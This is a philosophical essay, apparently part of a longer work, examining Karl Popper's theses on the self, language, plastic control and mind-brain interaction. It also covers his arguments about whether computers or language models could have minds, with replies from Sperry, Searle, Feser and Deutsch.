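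Dokulil notes that Popper twice mentions Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing at nineteen months, learned language by touch and graduated from university at 24. Keller later wrote that before her teacher came she did not know that she existed. This supports Popper, though she was recalling a time without language many years later. The psychologist Gordon Gallup reported evidence against Popper in 1970, when he found that chimpanzees can recognise themselves in a mirror. He put dye on their faces while they were unconscious, and they touched the marks when they later saw their reflections. So an animal can have something like an outside view of its own body without descriptive language. The experiment does not show that chimpanzees have any idea of their own past, so Popper could still defend that part of the thesis.

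Popper illustrates the fourth thesis with a story about his friend, the violinist Adolf Busch. After Busch played the Beethoven concerto in Zurich, another violinist, Bronisław Huberman, asked how he had managed a certain passage. Busch said it was quite simple, then found he could no longer play it. Popper calls this the centipede effect, after the centipede that could not walk once a spider had asked how it knew which leg to move. He explains that learned movements sink below conscious control so that we can attend to something else, as when a violinist thinks about the whole piece or a driver about the traffic.

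One listener asked why a skill that took so much effort to learn should count as "lower". Popper replied that he meant lower in the hierarchy of control. He could talk to the audience and lift a leg without thinking about his balance, but if he began to fall, balancing would become conscious again. Later experiments confirm the centipede effect. In 2002 the psychologist Sian Beilock and colleagues found that experienced footballers dribbled worse with their better foot when they had to focus on how it touched the ball, whereas this focus helped beginners.

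### Does the self act in the speech centre?

Descartes thought that mind and body interact in the pineal gland, a small organ deep in the brain. People ridiculed this idea, but Popper says his own answer is very similar. He thinks full consciousness depends on language, so he conjectures that the self acts on the brain in the speech centre. He promises some experimental tests of this conjecture in the sixth lecture.

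The brain handles language mainly on one side. Popper and Eccles (1977), in *The Language Centres of the Human Brain*, report that about 95% of people with aphasia, the loss of language through brain damage, have damage in the left hemisphere. At the California Institute of Technology, the neuroscientist Roger Sperry ran experiments with patients whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain to treat severe epilepsy. Only the right hemisphere received a picture shown on the left of a patient's field of view. The patient would usually say that he had seen nothing, but his left hand could pick out the object by touch. In a lecture at the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings, Eccles based his account of mind and brain on these experiments and on the speech areas.

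The patients' answers show only what they could report in words, not that the self is on the side that talks. Sperry later found evidence against that idea. In 1979 he and two colleagues showed photographs to the right hemispheres of two such patients, who recognised themselves and people they knew, and reacted with appropriate feelings.

Ikeda doubts Popper's conjecture for other reasons. Popper gives little direct argument for it, modern neuroscience makes it look dubious, and hardly any researchers have taken it seriously. Ikeda adds that developing it successfully would be a major contribution to philosophy.

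Studies of people with severe aphasia give a more direct test. If the self acts on the brain only through the speech centre, heavy damage there should stop a person from reasoning and acting on the result. In 2005 Rosemary Varley and colleagues described three men with large injuries to the language areas of the left hemisphere. The men had severe trouble with grammar and could not reliably tell who did what to whom in a sentence. Yet all three could still do arithmetic, including sums with brackets, where the order of the steps matters. An earlier study by Varley and Michael Siegal had found that a man with severe aphasia could still reason about causes and work out what somebody with a false belief would think.

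These results are strong evidence against the third thesis but weaker evidence against the others. Arithmetic belongs to World 3, so a man who can still do it has access to World 3 without relying on his damaged language areas. The men had also learned to speak long before their injuries, so language may be necessary for becoming a self even if a person can remain one after losing most of it. Popper could have given up the claim that mind and brain interact in the speech centre and kept the rest of his theory, because the dependence of thought on language does not imply that they interact in one place.

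### Freedom and the control of theories

Popper first worked out the idea of plastic control in a 1965 lecture named after the physicist Arthur Holly Compton. As *Freedom And Plastic Control* (2020) explains, Compton had asked how abstract things such as aims, rules and agreements could influence people's movements. His example was his own promise to give a lecture. His work had since taken him to the Rocky Mountains and Italy, and from a physical point of view his arrival on the right day was very improbable, yet the audience confidently expected him. The promise controlled his movements plastically, because he could keep it by many different routes and could have cancelled if something more important had come up.

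Theories control people in a similar way, not always for the better. Popper told a questioner that Freud's theory was one of those false theories that become partly true when people believe them. The more people talk about sex, he said, the larger the part it plays in their lives. But people can examine a theory, find its mistakes and replace it, which they cannot do with a reflex.

This ability is central to Popper's view of freedom, the subject of the sixth lecture. Ikeda describes this freedom as the work of using criticism to break down the framework of ideas in which each of us is imprisoned. We are always inside some framework, but we can widen it through discussion, which animals cannot do. In a passage from the lecture that Panafidina cites, Popper says that even the most rational people are in many ways very irrational. He sees rationality as a task that is hard to achieve even in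 part, not as a fact about people. According to Dokulil, he also connects freedom with responsibility.

This is an attractive account of how people can escape from their own opinions, but it doesn't settle the older question of whether they could have chosen otherwise. A person's upbringing may determine which criticisms he finds convincing. If so, his earlier theories and experiences determine how he revises his theories, even if those revisions improve them. Popper wanted more than this because he thought freedom needs a physical world open to influence from outside.

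### Sperry's one-substance reply

Popper also thought the mind's control counted against physicalism. Roger Sperry (1980) agreed that the mind controls the brain but denied that this supports dualism, the view that mind and matter are two separate kinds of thing. He had argued since 1964 that conscious states emerge from brain activity and then govern it, and he thought Popper had reached basically the same solution in 1965. Popper and Eccles cited Sperry's work in their 1977 book, and Sperry wrote to explain why he did not side with them.

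One of Sperry's examples is a wheel rolling downhill. The wheel as a whole carries its atoms along, whatever each would have done by itself, though it consists only of atoms in a certain arrangement. His other example is a television set. An engineer who fully understands the electronics may still be unable to explain from them why Mary struck John on channel 4, yet the programme determines from moment to moment how electrons flow through the set. Sperry thought that a train of thought governs the firing of nerve cells in the same way, without interrupting the physics or chemistry of the brain. He admitted that the comparison has limits, since television programmes come from a studio whereas the brain largely produces its own.

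Popper's own examples fit this view well. Gajewski reports that Popper later used the governor of a steam engine, which controls the behaviour of the molecules in the steam, to illustrate how a whole acts on its parts. A governor is a physical object, so control and feedback are not evidence that the controller is more than physical.

Popper's account of skills raises the same difficulty for him. He said that a mastered skill sinks into physiology. When a questioner mentioned experiments in which rats seemed to learn a maze from injections of RNA taken from trained rats, he doubted the results but said that the carrier of a learned pattern might well be chemical. If the fingering of a concerto can pass from conscious control into body chemistry and still guide the hand, a physicalist will ask why the conscious control could not have been physical too.

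Sperry's theory also has a problem. He wrote that higher-level forces overwhelm the lower ones, but gravity and the forces between neighbouring atoms are enough to determine where every atom in the wheel goes. The wheel's shape affects how these forces combine, but it is not an additional force. If thoughts are related to nerve cells in the same way, they don't overwhelm anything. This doesn't undermine Sperry's reply to Popper, which requires only that mental control be possible in a world with one kind of substance.

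Popper and Sperry may have been closer than Sperry thought. In the fifth lecture Popper restates Descartes's theory without referring to substances. The philosopher Danny Frederick points out that Popper took mental properties to be distinct from physical ones but did not consider the mind a separate substance. Frederick adds that his approach to free will can be translated into a physicalist one. Sperry objected above all to what Popper and Eccles had added to the theory of control. Eccles believed that the self has a supernatural origin and survives the death of the brain, and Popper believed that some World 3 objects exist without physical embodiment.

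Sperry and Popper disagreed about determinism. Sperry held that if the same elements come together in the same way under the same conditions, the same new properties will always emerge. He thought that human choices have causes, but that these include the person's own memories, values and reasoning, so people still determine what they do. Popper insisted that the controls were loose and the future open. Sperry replied that the degree of looseness was not critical to the argument for mental control, and he seems to be right. An animal can have a wide range of responses and adjust them by feedback even if every response has a sufficient physical cause.

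## What Popper said about computers and machine minds

Plastic control does not require a living body, since a program that learns from its mistakes also has a range of responses and changes through feedback. This raises the question of whether a machine could have a mind, which Popper addresses in three short paragraphs of the fifth lecture, after his attack on physicalism.

### A very expensive pencil

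Popper mentions the claim that our brains, or perhaps our minds, are computers, or the other way round. He says people also claim, with a very straight face, that computers have brains as good as ours or better. He replies with Einstein's saying that his pencil was cleverer than he was. Popper takes Einstein to have meant that with a pencil he could get results he had not foreseen. Popper agrees, and says this is why we make pencils. We would not use one if we could get no further with it than without it. He considers a computer only a grander pencil, bigger, better, more powerful and above all incredibly expensive, and says nobody would build one if it were no cleverer than an ordinary pencil.

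Popper had already used the saying in a footnote on computers in *Of Clouds and Clocks*, his 1965 lecture in memory of Compton: "'My pencil is more intelligent than I', Einstein used to say." Garson O'Toole of the website Quote Investigator reports no direct evidence of the saying in Einstein's writings or speeches in *My pencil and I are more clever than I am* (2022). A colleague then found it in a 1936 biography of the theologian Adolf von Harnack. According to O'Toole, Harnack used it to explain how he had written a complicated book so quickly. Harnack presided over the society that ran Einstein's institute in Berlin, so Einstein may have picked up the joke there. Popper met Einstein at Princeton in 1950 and could have heard it from him.

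In O'Toole's title, the pencil and its owner together are cleverer than the owner alone. This version suits Popper's purpose better because it gives the pencil no cleverness of its own. He came close to it in *The Self and Its Brain* (1977), where he suggested that a pencil makes us more than twice as clever and that a computer might make us more than a hundred times as clever. He saw no need for an upper limit.

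Popper therefore grants that computers can outperform and surprise us. He asserts that they are tools, but he does not argue that no machine could be conscious, and the comparison with a pencil could not show this. Until the 1940s, a "computer" was a person whose job was to calculate. Observatories employed computers because the astronomers could not do all the sums themselves. These people were useful for the same reason a pencil is, yet they were conscious. The reply also does not address the first of the two claims, since the brain might work as a computer does even though nobody built it as a tool.

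### The cat called Mike

Popper's arguments about machine minds are in his other works. The earliest, in his 1953 paper on language, compares machines to a pen. A wall thermometer expresses its own state and signals the temperature. It may even seem to describe the weather, especially if it keeps a written record, but we hold its maker responsible for the description. The thermometer is only an instrument for describing, as a pen is. Popper thinks the same is true of every physical machine, however complicated.

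Popper grants his opponents that engineers can build a machine to any behavioural specification. He imagines one with a lens and a speaking apparatus. When asked what is in front of it, it answers "cat" or "dog", or says that it doesn't know, and now and then it says that it is getting tired and wants to be left alone. Popper says the machine still doesn't describe anything, because describing means speaking about something intentionally. So two speakers may utter the same words while only one of them is describing.

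Some philosophers would object that if no observation can distinguish the two, there is no difference between them. Popper answers with the example of two pound notes that are physically identical, including the serial number. At least one must be a forgery, however perfect it is. This is true of banknotes because a note is genuine only if the right bank issued it. But human insulin made by bacteria in a factory is as genuine as insulin from a pancreas, because it is the same molecule. Popper gives no reason to think that minds are more like banknotes than like insulin.

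His other argument concerns a machine that produces the word "Mike" whenever it detects a certain ginger cat. Popper argues that the machine does not name the cat, even though the cat causes the word. The causes also include the machine's earlier state of readiness, and the effects continue after the word. We choose to treat the cat and the word as the two ends of this chain, and we could equally take only the last part of the sound, "Ike", as the name. He concludes that naming requires knowledge that "Mike" is the cat's name and an intention to use it as one. Since naming is the simplest kind of description, he infers that no physical theory of causes can explain description or argument.

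The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars took this to mean that nobody can define "about" in behavioural terms, and objected that dualism does not follow from that. In *A Note on the Body-Mind Problem*, Popper (1955) agreed that it does not follow but denied having argued that way. He said his thesis concerned what physical theories could explain, and that he would hate to philosophise with arguments about what cannot be defined.

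The cat argument works well against a machine that simply reacts, but less well against one that somebody has trained. Suppose the machine used to say "Mike" to every ginger cat, and its trainer corrected it until it said the word only to this one. The machine can now make a mistake, and its history explains why the word goes with the cat and not with the image on the lens. The American philosopher Fred Dretske developed a theory of meaning along these lines. In the essay *Popper contra computationalism*, the philosopher Edward Feser thinks that Dretske's theory accounts at most for signalling, because a description also requires concepts, such as that of a cat. But the theory does remove the difficulty about where the causal chain begins and ends.

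In the 1953 paper, Popper also concedes that if we found a machine whose mechanism we did not understand and whose behaviour was very human, we might wonder whether it had a mind and whether we should avoid causing it pain. He thinks the doubt would vanish once we knew completely how it was constructed, how to copy it and who was responsible for its design. Engineers can copy a language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text, and they know which company made it. But they did not program its abilities line by line, and they understand only parts of how it produces its answers. By Popper's standard, then, it would be reasonable to wonder whether it has a mind. The standard is doubtful, though, because finding out how something works does not change whether it has a mind.

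### Logic and Turing's challenge

In 1977 Popper returned to computers while discussing an argument by the biologist J. B. S. Haldane. Haldane had written in 1932 that if materialism is true, the laws of chemistry, not those of logic, determine our opinions, so we could not know that materialism is true. In *Materialism Criticized*, Popper points out that a computer is a counterexample to this argument as it stands, because it obeys the laws of physics and also works according to logic. He adds, however, that it does so because human minds designed it that way.

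In the same discussion, Popper argues that the standards of logic are not physical properties. He notes that very different machines can follow the same logic, and that two computers can be almost exactly alike even though only one of them reasons correctly. Intel's Pentium chip is a later example. In 1994, the mathematician Thomas Nicely found that it got certain divisions wrong. The cause was a few missing entries in a table inside the chip. The faulty chips obeyed the laws of physics like any others, and their answers were wrong only by the standards of arithmetic.

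Popper's physicalist suggests defining the standard of logic as whatever a certain computer does. The interactionist replies that this computer may break down too. This is a good reply, but it does not count against machine minds, since Popper makes the same claim about "a brain mechanism or a computer mechanism". If brains can think even though their physics does not fix the standards of logic, then the same fact about computers cannot show that they don't think.

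Feser finds a stronger argument here, which he says anticipates one that the American philosopher John Searle later developed. Computers manipulate symbols, but nothing in the physics of a device makes one of its states a symbol. People give the states their meaning, as they do with ink on paper. If computation exists only because people interpret a device as computing, it cannot explain the minds that do the interpreting. But even if the meaning of the symbols depends on us, much of their structure does not, so we cannot interpret a device however we like. If we interpret a pocket calculator as adding, for example, that interpretation has to fit every sum we might key in, and very few objects would pass that test.

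Later in *The Self and Its Brain*, Popper considers whether computers can think and says "without hesitation that they cannot", despite what he calls his unbounded respect for Alan Turing. He predicts that nobody will build electronic computers "with conscious subjective experience". Turing, the British mathematician, had proposed in 1950 that we judge a machine by whether people can tell it from a human in a written conversation. According to Popper, Turing also challenged his critics to specify how a human is superior to a computer, so that he could build a computer to refute them. McMullin, in a 1992 thesis on artificial intelligence, quotes Popper's advice that the challenge "should not be taken up". Popper says that any sufficiently precise specification could in principle be used to program a computer, and that in any case the challenge is about behaviour, not experience. He had already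 called the challenge a trap in the 1965 footnote.

Popper concedes more than he needs to, because a precise description of a task does not always tell us how to program it. Turing himself had proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, even though the task is precise. But as far as anybody knows, humans cannot do this either, so the proof does not help Popper's side.

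This concession also conflicts with Popper's evolutionary argument, which is a more serious problem. He holds that consciousness evolved because it helped animals to survive. Yet he also allows that a machine without consciousness could in principle match any behaviour we specify. If so, natural selection could have produced unconscious animals that behaved just as real animals do, and consciousness would have given animals no advantage. McMullin notes that Popper's argument against the identity theory depends on this separation of behaviour from experience, which identity theorists deny. Popper could reply that evolution has to work with what is available. Wings are useful to birds even though a rocket can fly without them. This reply would save the evolutionary argument, but consciousness would then be only one way of achieving plastic control.

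In a 1993 discussion with the Swedish researchers Ingemar Lindahl and Peter Århem, Popper again criticised the Turing test and the computer theory of mind. He also proposed that the mind resembles a physical force, since both have a location but no extension, and both act on bodies while depending on them. In *Popper on the Mind-Brain Relation* (2021), Århem writes that Popper identified the unconscious part of the mind with electromagnetic fields in the brain, on which the conscious mind acts. If this is correct, running the right program would not be enough to produce a mind, because the program could run on hardware with very different fields. Århem is sympathetic to the hypothesis but calls it highly speculative. He notes that the field around a nerve cell is normally many times too weak to make a resting cell fire, though Popper thought it might influence cells that were already active.

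### Tables that nobody reads

Popper gave machines much more credit when he wrote about knowledge. In *Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject*, a 1967 lecture, he imagines a computer that calculates and prints a series of books of logarithms. The books go to libraries, but they are too cumbersome to use, and nobody will ever look at many of the figures. Popper says that each figure still contains objective knowledge because somebody could understand it.

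This fits his view that contents do not depend on anybody's state of mind, but it is harder to reconcile with his definition of World 3 as the products of human minds. He has an easy answer for logarithms. People invented them, and the computer only works out the figures in the tables, which already followed from that invention, just as the properties of the primes follow from counting.

The example also weakens the 1953 argument. Popper wrote then that once we understand a machine, "we shall not seriously argue with it" unless we think it is passing on a person's arguments. But if a printed figure can be correct even though nobody has thought it, a printed argument can be valid even though nobody has thought it, too. We can examine the argument, find mistakes in it or learn from it without first deciding whether its source has a mind.

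### Could a machine have full consciousness?

We can use the five theses on the self to ask what a machine would need to have one. A language model can describe things and argue about them, so it works with contents of World 3. It can state and apply theories about space, time, physical bodies and other people. When it operates a robot or another computer, it can detect a problem and try another way, which is plastic control. It can also criticise a theory and suggest a better one. It also meets the condition that electrons did not, because what was said earlier in a conversation affects what it says next.

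Other conditions are harder for a language model to meet. Popper requires a self to have a theory of its own body as something that lasts, and of how sleep and waking regularly alternate, but a language model has no body. A robot that kept a record of its past and shut down every night to recharge would come closer to meeting these conditions. Popper would presumably not require other kinds of being to have a speech centre, since it is a part of the human brain.

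On Popper's account, a language model most obviously lacks everything that came before language, starting with pleasure and pain. It can argue, but nobody has shown that it has anything like hunger or fear. The five theses are about what turns an animal's consciousness into a person's, and they assume that the animal is already conscious. A machine could therefore appear to an observer to do everything the theses require without feeling anything.

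### Deutsch's reply

The Oxford physicist David Deutsch, a founder of the theory of quantum computing, accepts Popper's account of how knowledge grows but rejects his conclusion about machines. In 1985 Deutsch argued that the laws of physics allow a universal computer, one that could simulate any finite physical system. He applies this argument to the brain in his 2012 essay *Creative Blocks*. Since the brain is a physical system, a suitable program could do whatever the brain does, given enough time and memory, so thinking machines must be possible.

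Popper can avoid this conclusion because he denies that physical laws fully account for what brains do. If World 3 affects the brain in ways that physics doesn't describe, a simulation based on physics would omit those effects. The disagreement is therefore about causal closure, which Popper had not disproved.

Searle would object at a different point. He says a computer can simulate a rainstorm without making anybody wet, so a simulated mind need not be a mind. McMullin replies that this comparison helps only if we already believe that minds, like rainstorms, need particular physical powers. A simulated calculation, for instance, is a real calculation. Deutsch therefore has a strong case that machines could do all our intellectual work, but a weaker one that they would have experiences.

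Deutsch thinks that a convincing conversation proves little. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he says that the important question is whether the program or its programmer created the ideas in its answers, and that we can settle this only by explaining how the program works. Popper thought in 1953 that such an explanation would show that a machine has no mind, whereas Deutsch thinks it could show that a machine thinks. Like Popper, he believes that creativity consists of conjecture and criticism, and he believes that nobody in 2012 knew how to program it. In September 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked him about a future model that worked out a theory of quantum gravity and could explain why it had chosen the problem and how it had solved it. Deutsch agreed that this would convince him.

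### An algorithm from the pencil

An imaginary case from computer science tests Popper's comparison. Suppose an electricity company wants to connect a group of towns and knows the cost of each line it could build between two of them. The cheapest network that connects them all is a minimum spanning tree. The Czech mathematician Otakar Borůvka published the first method for finding one in 1926. The ideal method would take linear time, so doubling the number of possible lines would only about double the time needed. In 1995 three computer scientists achieved this on average with a method that makes random choices, but it remained unknown whether a method without randomness could do the same.

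Suppose three researchers ask a language model for a linear-time method that makes no random choices. The model supplies all the main ideas, and the researchers only check the proof, simplify it and write it up.

Part of Popper's comparison between computers and pencils still holds in this case. People built the model because it can do things they cannot do without it, and it gives them a result they had not foreseen. But somebody who adds up a column of figures with a pencil already knows the method and uses the pencil only to keep track, whereas here the model supplies the method. In Popper's four-part scheme, people pose the problem, the model produces the tentative theory, and the three researchers help eliminate errors. Popper valued the second of these steps, which a pencil does not perform, for its boldness.

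Popper might reply that the model learned from what people had written, so the credit belongs to World 3. This is partly true, but human researchers also learn from what others have written, and we still credit them with their work. Popper would do better to give up his comparison of computers to pencils as an account of who does the intellectual work. He could keep his distinction between behaviour and experience, because the algorithm would run just as fast whether or not the model felt anything when it found it.
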